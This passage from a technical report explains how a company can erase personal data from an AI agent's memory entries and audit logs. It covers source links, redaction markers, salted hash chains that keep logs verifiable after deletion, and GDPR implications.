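The zeros in the last row may understate recovery of the same kind of data. Chen and colleagues counted a secret as recovered only if the agent repeated it word for word. If "I'm having chemotherapy" had become "the designer is being treated for cancer" in a summary, a search for the original words would have missed it. They also ran the deletion tests on only 50 chat histories and two older models, and didn't look for traces in caches or in the numerical representations that memory software uses for searching.

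To erase a fact completely, the company has to find every entry that came from it. A write-time record helps with this as much as with an audit, because its source links connect the deleted message to the entries made from it, and those entries to any later summaries. Without links, the company has to search the store for text that resembles the message. The company should also check saved prompts, since each may contain another copy of the entry. If the prompts only reference text in a single archive, the company needs to delete the text only once.

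Chen and colleagues tried three ways of cleaning the derived entries: having the model summarise the cleaned messages again, removing the secret everywhere and dropping any entry left empty, and replacing the secret with the marker "[REDACTED]". All three reduced recovery to zero, so a company can choose the marker, which suits an audit best because it lets a reviewer see that something is missing. A fresh summary could mislead a reviewer trying to explain an earlier action, because it looks as though the agent had never stored the fact.

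### What a hash of deleted data still proves

A company that erases a record may want to keep the record's hash so that reviewers can still verify the rest of the log. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed statement for each finished task that lists the location and hash of every session log behind it. If the company deletes one of those logs, the signature remains valid. It shows that the signer cited a log with that hash, but not what the log contained.

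The hash becomes useful again if a copy turns up elsewhere. Suppose the company has deleted email 88 but kept its hash, and the mail provider still has the email. If the provider's copy has the same hash, the reviewer knows it is identical to the deleted one. But even an extra line in the header of the provider's copy would prevent a match.

A hash can also reveal what the company meant to erase. If the deleted record contained only a six-digit customer number, there are a million possible values, and anyone with the hash can hash each one to see which matches. An ordinary laptop can do this in about a second. The method works even if the hash function is secure, because there are so few values to try.

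Longer records can be just as easy to guess. If someone knows that an entry reads "Supplier invoices go to account" followed by four digits, they have only 10,000 versions to try. If the record also includes an unknown time of day to the minute, the number rises to 10,000 × 1,440, or 14.4 million, which a computer can still try in seconds. Including the previous entry's hash, as a hash chain does, gives no protection, because that hash is in the log for anyone to read.

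The remedy is to add a secret random value, often called a salt, before hashing. Write *x*ᵢ for the content of record *i*, *s*ᵢ for its salt, *H* for the hash function and *h*ᵢ for the record's hash in the chain. The software computes

*c*ᵢ = *H*(*s*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ),

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *c*ᵢ).

A guesser who doesn't know a random 128-bit salt would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts for each possible customer number. If the company stores the salt beside the hash, the guesser can read it and again needs only a million attempts.

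To erase the record, the company deletes *x*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ and keeps *c*ᵢ. A reviewer can still verify the chain, since computing *h*ᵢ requires only *c*ᵢ, the record's number and the previous hash. The company has to set this up when it writes the log, because changing how it computes an old hash would alter every later hash.

If the company destroys the salt and the mail provider later produces a copy of email 88, nobody can check that copy against *c*ᵢ. The company could instead leave the salt with an independent party who would release it only in a dispute. But as long as someone can use the salt to link the hash to a person, the hash is probably still personal data under the GDPR, so the company would need a legal basis for keeping the hash.

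The company should also log the deletion, including the record's number, the date, the legal reason and the person who approved it, but not the deleted content. Otherwise a reviewer who finds an empty record can't tell whether the company was honouring the designer's request or hiding evidence.
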